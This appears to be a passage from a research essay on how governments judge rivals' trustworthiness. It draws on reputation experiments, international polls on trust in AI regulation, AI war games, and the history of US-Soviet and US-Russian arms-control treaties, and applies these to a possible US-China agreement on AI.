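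| What changes | Sign of rising trust | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Planners allow more time to react to an attack | Better surveillance |
| Deployments | The government moves forces away from the rival | A greater threat elsewhere |
| Reserves | It gives up a protection it could afford to keep | It found a cheaper one |
| Ambiguous incidents | Officials accept that a breach may be a mistake | They want to protect a deal they signed |

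The reverse changes would suggest that trust had fallen, though they too could have other causes. For example, a government might move forces towards a rival because it had lost a base elsewhere.

British policy towards the United States shows why historians have to read plans and private papers together. Between 1904 and 1906 Britain closed its naval dockyards at Halifax and Esquimalt and withdrew its garrisons from Canada, leaving Canada largely dependent on American goodwill. This looks like trust in American restraint by Keating and Ruzicka's test of hedging, but Britain also needed its ships nearer home because Germany was building a large fleet. Lord Selborne, the head of the Admiralty, had also written privately in 1901 that the Americans could build a larger navy than Britain's if they chose to pay for it. His letter suggests that British officials had at least partly given up on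 defending Canada. To show that they also trusted the United States, a historian would need papers in which they explained why it would not attack.

Researchers would have to examine planning papers on AI separately for trust in a rival's compliance and trust in its restraint. Trust in compliance would show in whether officials assumed cheating when there were gaps in the monitoring of an agreement, and in how much computing power they held in reserve in case of it. A government that trusted its rival's restraint would go further, and accept the rival taking a lead that it could not later reverse or sabotage. It might also drop plans to attack the rival's data centres, but this would be evidence of trust only if the attacks would still work, not if the government dropped them because the centres had moved underground.

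American agencies generally review secret papers for release after 25 years and can withhold the most sensitive for much longer. China's foreign ministry opened many older files in the 2000s, then closed most of them.

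## Experiments and opinion polls

Researchers can use experiments to study how people judge a state without waiting for archives to open. They invent the state's record, randomly assign people to see different versions of it, and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the record. Researchers can't isolate a cause this way using archives and dispute records.

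Most of these experiments concern resolve, as most of the archival research does, and most of the participants are students or ordinary Americans.

### Reputations in the laboratory

Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, had Princeton University students play a game in which a defender faces four or eight challengers in turn. Each challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to fight or back down. A third of the defenders are strong and earn more by fighting. The others are weak, and get 160 points for backing down, 70 for fighting, and 300 if the challenger stays away. Challengers don't know which kind of defender they face, but they can see how the defender dealt with earlier challengers. A weak defender who fights gives up 90 points now and gains 140 for every later challenger who stays away as a result, so a bluff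 raises the defender's total if it deters just one.

The bluffs worked. Challengers were significantly more likely to take on a defender who had backed down before, and weak defenders who fought the first challenger earned less in that round but more in later ones. But many players were slow to see this. The standard model predicts that the first three of the eight challengers will not challenge a defender who has not yet backed down, but the vast majority of first challengers did. Nearly half of the weak defenders never tried to build a reputation, and some explained afterwards that they had taken the 160 points every time.

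The game also shows why a record of fighting can mislead. When Tingley and Walter ran a version with no later challengers to impress, weak defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time. In the game with eight challengers, about half of the weak defenders fought the first challenger after they had had some practice. The payoffs for a single fight were the same in both versions. A government that fights partly to impress others, as Truman did in Korea, may also look more aggressive than it is, so each of its wars is weaker evidence that it is expansionist. But the defenders in the game fought people who had challenged them, so the result does little to excuse a state that invades a country that had not challenged it.

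Tingley and Walter warn that students in a laboratory may not behave like heads of government, though they add that Princeton students have also been through a very competitive selection process.

Yoder and Haynes ran the laboratory test closest to the problem of trust. They tested Kydd's model and found that benign players often failed to cooperate. This result is more discouraging because they deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation. The model predicts that two benign players will always end up cooperating under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust in the experiment. Yoder and Haynes had first tried the game with only the lowest level of trust, and added higher levels because cooperation fell so far below the prediction. The players did learn from each other's conduct, however. After a partner cooperated, they reported a larger rise in trust when the partner had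 risked more.

### Does a reputation outlast the leader?

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, wanted to know whether a reputation belongs to a country or to the person running it. In August 2014 they recruited 1,804 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B and estimated the chance that A would back down. The researchers varied four facts at random:

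- whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes with B
- whether A still had the same leader
- whether A's leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little
- whether A was stronger than B, weaker, or about equal

Participants who read that A had stood firm before estimated, on average, an 80% chance that it would stand firm this time. Those who read that it had backed down estimated 35%. The 45-percentage-point gap was about the same whether A was the stronger or the weaker side, which is evidence against Press's claim that observers judge credibility by power and interests alone.

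But the participants knew little else about Country A. Someone with only a handful of facts about a country, two of them about earlier crises, will probably use them. Officials know thousands of facts about a real rival, so the experiment shows that people readily draw conclusions from past conduct, but not how much weight a government would give it.

When A had a new leader, its earlier conduct still made a difference of 35 points. The leader mattered most where one person made all the decisions. There, earlier conduct made a difference of 51 points under the same leader and 28 points under a new one, so a little over half of the reputation stayed with the country. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* describes growing agreement among scholars that reputations attach to both states and leaders. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, however, found no detectable effect of a change of leader in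 the dispute records, perhaps because those records don't separate powerful leaders from weak ones.

If rivals reason as these participants did, Xi's record should lose much of its value as evidence when he leaves office. An American president's record might too, because Renshon and colleagues expect reputations in democracies to depend more on the leader in areas where the leader faces few constraints, such as national security. A president who had won Beijing's trust over AI would then pass on only part of it to a successor. But the participants judged resolve, and people may reason differently about whether a country would abuse its power.

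### Who believes a concession?

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, questioned the theory that costly signals work on anyone who can see that they are costly. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people most likely to change their minds after a costly signal were those who had needed the least reassurance to begin with, so the signal made opinion more divided.

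Bayes' rule does not predict this. In the earlier example of restraint that required a large sacrifice, trust rose by 0.32 for an observer who began at 0.5 and by 0.33 for one who began at 0.2. Sceptics should therefore have been just as easy to move, unless they also thought the signal required little sacrifice. Some probably did, since people who distrust Iran can usually find a self-interested motive for its concessions. The result is discouraging for a government that hopes to win over a rival's hawks. A treaty would need votes from senators who were not already in favour of an agreement, and they might be less impressed than its supporters if China opened its data centres to inspection.

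*Quick on the Draw* found a related imbalance among Americans. They saw the mobilization of even a small part of a foreign army as hostile, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some imbalance is reasonable because ordinary restraint reveals little, but a large withdrawal reveals more, since it would leave an expansionist state less able to attack. Dulles similarly discounted milder Soviet conduct.

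Governments also judge their rivals in committees, and discussion may make their judgments worse. In a large experiment by Kertzer and several co-authors, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did. The groups then changed their estimates less when new information arrived, and seemed to give more weight to their first impressions than to anything they learned later.

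Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans, but Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China. They found evidence in both publics of the thinking behind the security dilemma, in which each side arms for defence and fails to see how threatening this looks to the other. Asking people to take the other side's point of view, a common remedy, helped less than many scholars had assumed and sometimes backfired. That makes sense if people who imagine themselves in a rival's position conclude that the rival has good reason to be hostile.

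Experimenters have paid much less attention to trust in restraint. In one survey experiment, a national sample of Americans considered a coercive dispute with China. The results supported the argument that a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint even for its threats to work, which fits Sechser's explanation of why strong states often fail to coerce weak ones. But leaving a country alone after one concession is a much smaller test of restraint than declining to use a decisive strategic advantage.

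Results from ordinary citizens may not apply to presidents. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. This is some evidence that leaders reason like the public, but leaders also have secret intelligence, expert staff and years of dealings with a rival, so their decisions could still differ from those of survey respondents.

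### War games about AI

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing war game about the future of AI, teams act as governments and technology companies and make decisions over several rounds while their systems improve. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. Players often reached international agreements, but these often proved fragile. Races between teams tended to be destabilizing, and theft of AI systems through cyberattacks was a recurring problem.

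RAND, an American research institute, described an earlier game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players faced a confrontation in East Asia in which both sides relied heavily on autonomous weapons, and the machines' speed contributed to an unintended escalation. RAND has since run exercises in which players act as senior American officials during a sudden AI crisis.

These games are useful for finding possibilities that nobody had thought of, but they can't measure how likely any of them is. The designers decide beforehand how fast AI improves and how easily people lose control of it. If they make uncontrolled AI very dangerous, races will tend to end badly, whatever the players do. Sessions also differ in their players, events and often rules, so nobody can tell which difference produced the outcome. When Westerners play China, as they often do, and break an agreement,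 the organizers learn what Westerners think Beijing would do, and that expectation is itself a product of the distrust being studied.

To use such a game as a measurement, the designers would have to run it many times and randomly vary one condition, such as whether the team's rival had recently invaded a neighbour. Forty-three games would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Which powers people trust to regulate AI

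Polls reach far more people than laboratory experiments do, and some ask about AI directly. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports a spring 2025 survey that asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted each of the three to regulate AI effectively. Across the countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China, while a median of 60% distrusted China.

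Trust in the United States and China to regulate AI varied widely between countries. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States. More people trusted than distrusted China in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, but only 7% of people in Japan trusted it. Among Americans, 13% trusted China and 76% did not, while 44% trusted their own country and 43% trusted the EU.

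These answers closely match how much people like a country in general. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the figures were 55% and 21%. Turks who liked either country were therefore about equally likely to trust it on AI, although the two governments regulate AI very differently. Trust also varied with political leaning. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% of those on the left. People who were enthusiastic about AI were also more likely to trust whoever might regulate it. In Mexico, 56% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted China, compared with 32% of those who were mainly concerned.

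Pew asked about effective regulation, which is mostly a matter of competence, so the 27% and 37% don't measure trust in either power with transformative AI. Someone could think that China controls its technology companies well and still fear what the Chinese government would do with a decisive strategic advantage. The EU's high score supports this reading, since few respondents can have pictured the EU using AI to dominate the world.

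### The fall in America's standing

A year later, China had overtaken the United States in public opinion. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reported Pew's interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. In most of these countries, including Canada and Mexico, more people had a favourable view of China than of the United States. The United States was ahead in only six, among them Japan, India, South Korea and the Philippines. In the 20 countries where Pew has asked every year since 2023, the medians changed as follows.

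| Median share of adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable view of the United States | 58% | 54% | 48% | 36% |
| Favourable view of China | 32% | 33% | 38% | 46% |
| Confidence in the US president | 54% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Confidence in Xi Jinping | 19% | 19% | 25% | 31% |

Schulman and colleagues' published comparison covers leaders, personal freedoms and foreign policy, but not trust to regulate AI. If that trust still follows how much people like each country, it has probably shifted towards China. Turkey illustrates how large the shift might be. In 2026, 13% of Turks had a favourable view of the United States and 43% had a favourable view of China. If people who like and dislike each country still trusted it at the 2025 rates, about 18% of Turks would now trust the United States to regulate AI and about 36% would trust China. This projection would be wrong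 if people have since formed opinions about AI policy that depend less on their view of the country.

Two other questions that Pew asked in 17 middle-income countries come close to measuring the two kinds of trust. One asked how much each power interferes in the affairs of other countries, which is roughly a question about restraint. A median of 75% said the United States interferes a great deal or a fair amount, and 45% said this of China. The other asked whether each power is a reliable partner, which is nearer to trust in compliance. In South Africa, 72% called China reliable and 46% the United States. In the Philippines, where Chinese ships have rammed local vessels, 42% called China reliable and 81% the United States.

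The Philippine figures suggest that force matters to people near it. But Pew did not ask what kind of interference people had in mind, and tariffs, sanctions and support for opposition parties could all count. The timing doesn't show whether force drove the changes in opinion either. American forces seized Maduro a month before the interviews began, and the median favourable view of the United States was 12 points lower than in 2025, but it had already fallen by 10 points between 2023 and 2025. Over the same three years, opinion of China rose by 14 points, with no obvious change in China's military conduct to explain it.

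People also seem to revise their opinion of everything about a country at once. The share of Swedes who said that the American government respected its people's personal freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026. Some of them may have been reacting to events inside the United States, but a fall that steep suggests that dislike of American policy in general affected the answers. If so, the answers on interference probably reflect general dislike as well as particular interventions.

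A survey experiment could separate the effect of a country's past use of force on trust from the effects of its other characteristics. Researchers would describe an unnamed country, vary at random whether it had invaded a neighbour in the past ten years, and then ask whether it would keep an agreement on AI and whether it would use a decisive lead to coerce others. They could not name the United States or China, because respondents already have opinions of both. To detect a difference of five percentage points, say between 35% and 40% of people trusting the country, they would need about 1,500 people in each group.

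### Opinion in China

China was not among Pew's 36 countries, and foreign organizations need official approval to run surveys there. Chinese institutions do poll on foreign affairs, and in late 2022 the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing found that most Chinese adults had an unfavourable opinion of the United States. Going by Pew's results elsewhere, most people with that opinion would probably not trust the United States to regulate AI, let alone dominate it.

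International polls about AI that include China have mostly measured attitudes toward the technology. Edelman, a public relations firm, reported in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. If Chinese citizens are less afraid of AI, they may put less pressure on their government to slow it down, though the Chinese government has less need to follow public opinion than the US government does.

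Answers to political questions in China need particular caution. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) compared direct questions with a method that lets people hide their individual answers, and found that direct questions overstated support for the government by about 25 percentage points. People may feel freer to criticize the United States than their own leaders, but when the official line is hostile to the United States, even sincere answers partly reflect what state media have told people.

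### Who should run advanced AI?

Americans say they care about leading in AI, but how strongly they say so depends on how the question is asked. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 adults surveyed in spring 2025 rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. The same share chose 6 or more when asked how concerned they would be if China led. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) gave 3,488 adults a choice of phrases in June 2026, and 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, while another 34% called it somewhat important. When asked which country was ahead, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, and a third weren't sure.

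In the RAND survey, people who knew more about AI attached more importance to American leadership, but they were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND concludes that the worry comes from rivalry with China in general. This is consistent with Turkey and Australia, where people judged a country's handling of AI largely by their existing opinion of that country.

The same 2,000 people also said whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that the most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who did pick an arrangement, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Fewer chose the US government or private firms on their own. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion,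 but it could just as well mean that people trusted nobody on the list. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) had found that Americans had only low to moderate trust in governments, companies and other bodies to manage AI.

With other answers held constant, each extra point of concern about a Chinese lead in AI raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14%. Each extra point of importance given to monitoring AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23%. Respondents were not told whether China would belong to the partnership, and many may have imagined a group of American allies, so support for sharing control with Beijing could be much lower.

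Leadership by a great power may also damage an international body's standing. In a survey experiment in Brazil and France, Arias and Hulvey (2024, *China's Leadership of IOs*) found that Chinese leadership of the United Nations improved China's reputation but made people regard the organization as less legitimate. American leadership of international organizations also lowered their legitimacy, which Arias and Hulvey had not expected. If people react the same way to an international AI agency, it would have more authority in other countries without American or Chinese leadership.

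Some surveys are too small to use. Two experiments, with 39 and 40 American participants, found overwhelming agreement that no single country should have sole control of superintelligent AI. In one, participants played the president, and 90% of conservatives but only 20% of liberals authorized a pre-emptive strike on China after an AI breakthrough. A percentage from 40 people has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points, and the margin for each political group is wider still. People might also oppose one country having sole control of almost anything, not just AI.

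### Would China keep an agreement?

The most direct poll question about compliance comes from a partisan source, America's New Majority Project, which is associated with Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House. It found that 74% of Americans, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI. Only 4% of Americans trusted it a great deal. The project's summary gives no date or sample size and calls its two groups of voters the "New Majority" and the "Left Minority". Asking about "the Chinese Communist Party" instead of "China" probably also lowered trust. But Pew found that 76% of Americans distrusted China to regulate AI, so the general result is believable even if the exact figure isn't. The project's poll did not ask whether the United States would keep such an agreement.

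Distrust of China did not lead most of these people to support an AI race. At first, 19% preferred policies that allow rapid AI development and 66% preferred limits. After the pollsters asked them to consider the threat of China leading the world in AI, 33% supported developing AI as quickly as possible, but half still wanted limits.

In an earlier experiment, the Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans read one of three short articles about an AI arms race, or none. They generally agreed, though weakly, that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. Only the article that warned of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk changed opinions much, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. An article that gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking had no clear effect, so the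 reduction may be due more to Musk, or to chance, than to the argument. Participants' estimates of the likelihood of cooperation with China ranged from 40% on surveillance that violates privacy to 48% on making AI systems act in line with human values.

People can also support a treaty without trusting the other side to keep it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 American adults from volunteer panels, who read arguments for and against a ban on weapons that fire without human control. One argument against the ban was that enemies might use such weapons anyway and gain an advantage. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the ban convincing. Even so, 74% wanted the United States to work for a treaty, down from 81% in 2024, with almost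 no difference between Republicans and Democrats. The proposal included an international agency to enforce the ban.

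## Arms and technology agreements between rival powers

Most Americans seem to doubt that China would keep an agreement on AI. Rival powers have made agreements about dangerous technologies since 1945, and the history of those agreements is the most direct evidence of when a government is right to doubt that a rival will comply.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to an international body at the end of a long process. Other countries would have to trust the United States until then.

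*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants had drafted for the State Department that March. The consultants doubted that inspectors alone could stop cheating, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use. The authority would spread these plants across several countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied more on openness and cooperation than on prompt punishment.

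Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, made it harsher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to stop the Soviet Union from vetoing that punishment. He also insisted on starting with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. If the United States then changed its mind, it would have lost little and learned a good deal about potential Soviet targets. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He said that the Soviet Union's only two cards were America's ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether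 to continue the game.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that shifted the risk to the United States. It required countries to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, left each country to punish violations under its own laws, and kept the Security Council veto. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could know whether the Soviet Union had stopped its own bomb project. In Kydd's model, a first step builds trust if it is small enough for a nervous state to risk, but each of these plans demanded a very large first step from the rival.

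Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union trusted the other when they negotiated over the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Stalin had committed in August 1945 to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. American officials distrusted Soviet aims in Europe and Iran and had discovered Soviet atomic spying. They also saw little need to make concessions to avoid an arms race, because they overestimated how long the American monopoly would last. One war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda by the middle of 1946. In the December vote, ten countries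 supported the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto.

Each side took the other's offer for a trick, and each was at least partly right. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. It is therefore hard to argue that mistrust ruined a chance for agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even with much better diplomacy, because any inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

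They also list changes that might have made agreement possible. One is rough equality between the two countries in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made it easier to find a bargain with the same terms for each. If that is right, the United States and China are more likely to agree on AI while their systems are close in capability than after one has pulled ahead.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

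The United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Washington accepted these terms without much trust in Moscow. Richard Nixon had already ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States could still deter an attack with its missiles. Many Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans had really stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, has suggested that an American deception operation may have contributed to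 this disbelief by passing false reports about secret weapons to Moscow.

The Soviet Union expanded its programme as the treaty came into force. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organization. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, while the US government suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could settle the matter for over a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then went to Sverdlovsk and found that, on a single day, most of the victims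 had been in a narrow strip of the city directly downwind of the laboratory.

The Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention was about as serious as a treaty violation can be, but the United States neither left the convention nor resumed making biological weapons. The United States and Britain pressed Moscow in private, and in 1992 the three governments agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped within a few years because of disputes over access, and the State Department still accuses Russia of having an offensive biological weapons programme.

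The American response was mild because the violation did not leave the United States at the Soviet Union's mercy. In assurance-game terms, being exploited (S) was not much worse for Washington than a mutual race (P), so it needed very little trust to sign. A hidden project to build transformative AI might do far more damage to the side that kept its word, so a state would be reckless to accept a promise without inspections on the same grounds.

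### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, which they cut to one site each in 1974. The treaty banned wider defences because a country that could shoot down the missiles its rival had left after a first strike might be tempted to launch one. The ban kept both countries open to retaliation, and neither had to trust the other's restraint. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's.

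The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, pointing north-east over thousands of kilometres of Soviet land. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration called it a violation and suspected that the Soviet Union was starting to build a nationwide missile defence.

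Reagan's officials were right that the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but they were probably wrong about its purpose. It filled a gap in Soviet early warning and was much cheaper to build there than on the frozen ground of the far north-east. Some American intelligence analysts thought at the time that it would be poor at guiding interceptors. A rival who sees only the radar can't easily tell whether the government that built it was careless about its promises or planning to overpower someone.

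The discovery did not stop Reagan from signing a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, while the radar was still standing. But his administration and the next refused to conclude a treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. Moscow agreed to do so in September 1989, and a month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been a clear violation. The two countries signed the long-range treaty in 1991. American confidence recovered because the Soviet Union had dismantled the radar where satellites could see it, and because Gorbachev was making many other changes.

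The United States ended the ABM Treaty by withdrawing from it. George W. Bush announced the withdrawal in December 2001, giving the six months' notice that the treaty required, and said he wanted to build defences against states such as North Korea and Iran. Vladimir Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In March 2018 he was much angrier and presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

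Washington had broken no promise, so the withdrawal should not have damaged its reputation for compliance, but it did affect Russian beliefs about American restraint. The treaty had been an obstacle to a first strike without fear of retaliation, and the United States chose to leave it while Russia was weak. Putin had an incentive to exaggerate the fear of such a strike in 2018, two weeks before an election. But Chinese officials, whose country had a far smaller arsenal, had objected to American missile defences for the same reason.

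### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan liked to describe his approach with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and the treaty's verification was much stricter than that of any earlier treaty between the two countries. Inspectors visited bases at short notice, watched missiles being blown up and burned, and kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory in each country. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

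The Soviet government that destroyed these missiles on schedule was also running Biopreparat, its germ weapons programme. Its conduct under either treaty would have been a poor guide to its conduct under the other. The obvious difference is that inspectors were counting the missiles, but Gorbachev also wanted to end the missile race, and the officials who ran the biological programme kept some of it from civilian leaders. Still, the contrast is a strong reason to doubt that a state is equally trustworthy under every treaty.

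Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested at any range from a fixed launcher. American intelligence officials later said they believed Russia had first flown the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown it a shorter distance from a mobile one, and had used the two kinds of test together to develop a mobile missile of the forbidden range.

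Russia at first said it didn't know which missile the Americans meant. After Washington named it publicly in 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but gave its range as less than 500 kilometres. It accused the United States in turn of breaking the treaty with armed drones, target missiles, and missile-defence launchers in Romania that could also fire cruise missiles. The NATO allies endorsed the American finding in 2018, some after seeing secret evidence. With no inspectors in place, the public could rely only on the word of each government and its allies.

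The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile, using a launcher from the same family as the US missile-defense launchers in Romania. The Pentagon said the two were configured differently, but Russian officials said the test proved their complaint that the launchers in Romania could fire missiles the treaty banned. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did. NATO dismissed the promise because it believed Russia had already deployed them, and in August 2025 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by it.

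Each government also had a motive to leave the treaty that was unrelated to the other's cheating. The treaty barred both from building missiles that China was building in large numbers. Putin had complained in 2007 that it bound only Russia and America while Russia's neighbours armed themselves, and Trump's officials cited China's missiles when they explained the withdrawal. A state that has lost interest in a treaty has less reason to settle a dispute about compliance, and may even find the dispute convenient.

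### New START and what has followed it

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in April 2010. Its preamble, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), expressed a hope for relations based on "mutual trust, openness, predictability, and cooperation". The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. These limits did not depend on trust, because each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year and the two regularly exchanged data on where the weapons were.

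This worked well for nine years. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that the two countries then halted inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. They extended the treaty for five years in 2021. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" and took countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

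By its own account, Russia had thus kept its most important promise, but it had ended the means of checking it. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024, and that Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. The United States could still use satellites to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside each missile.

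In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump did not accept the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments have since given conflicting accounts of why. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023 after flouting it for years, so the United States would have been binding only itself. *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed Washington's wish to remain free to add weapons.

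Rubio's explanation is incomplete. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that an extension would not have been in America's interest even if the law had allowed one, because the treaty did not include China or cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. That objection would have applied even if Russia had fully complied.

For a few weeks there was talk of an informal arrangement. Axios reported that the two sides were close to agreeing to observe the limits for at least six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said it was hard to imagine an informal extension in this field, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). RFE/RL reported that Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, told an audience in Washington that he knew of no such agreement.

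*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, appeared six months after New START expired. A source in Russia's foreign ministry said that there were no contacts with the United States on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything new. Russia still said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in Washington, told the paper there was no information that the United States had exceeded them, but plenty of evidence that it was preparing to expand its arsenal.

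Both countries may have kept observing the limits of a treaty no longer in force, without inspections or an acknowledged agreement. This is closer to reliance on the other side's unwillingness to start an expensive arms race than to trust. It fails Keating and Ruzicka's test for trust because each country keeps thousands of warheads in reserve and could load more of them onto its missiles.

China has never accepted limits on its nuclear forces. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that Beijing says it won't negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller. China's position resembles the Soviet Union's in 1946. Openness is riskier for a small arsenal than for a large one, because an enemy that learns where a small force is based has a better chance of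 destroying all of it.

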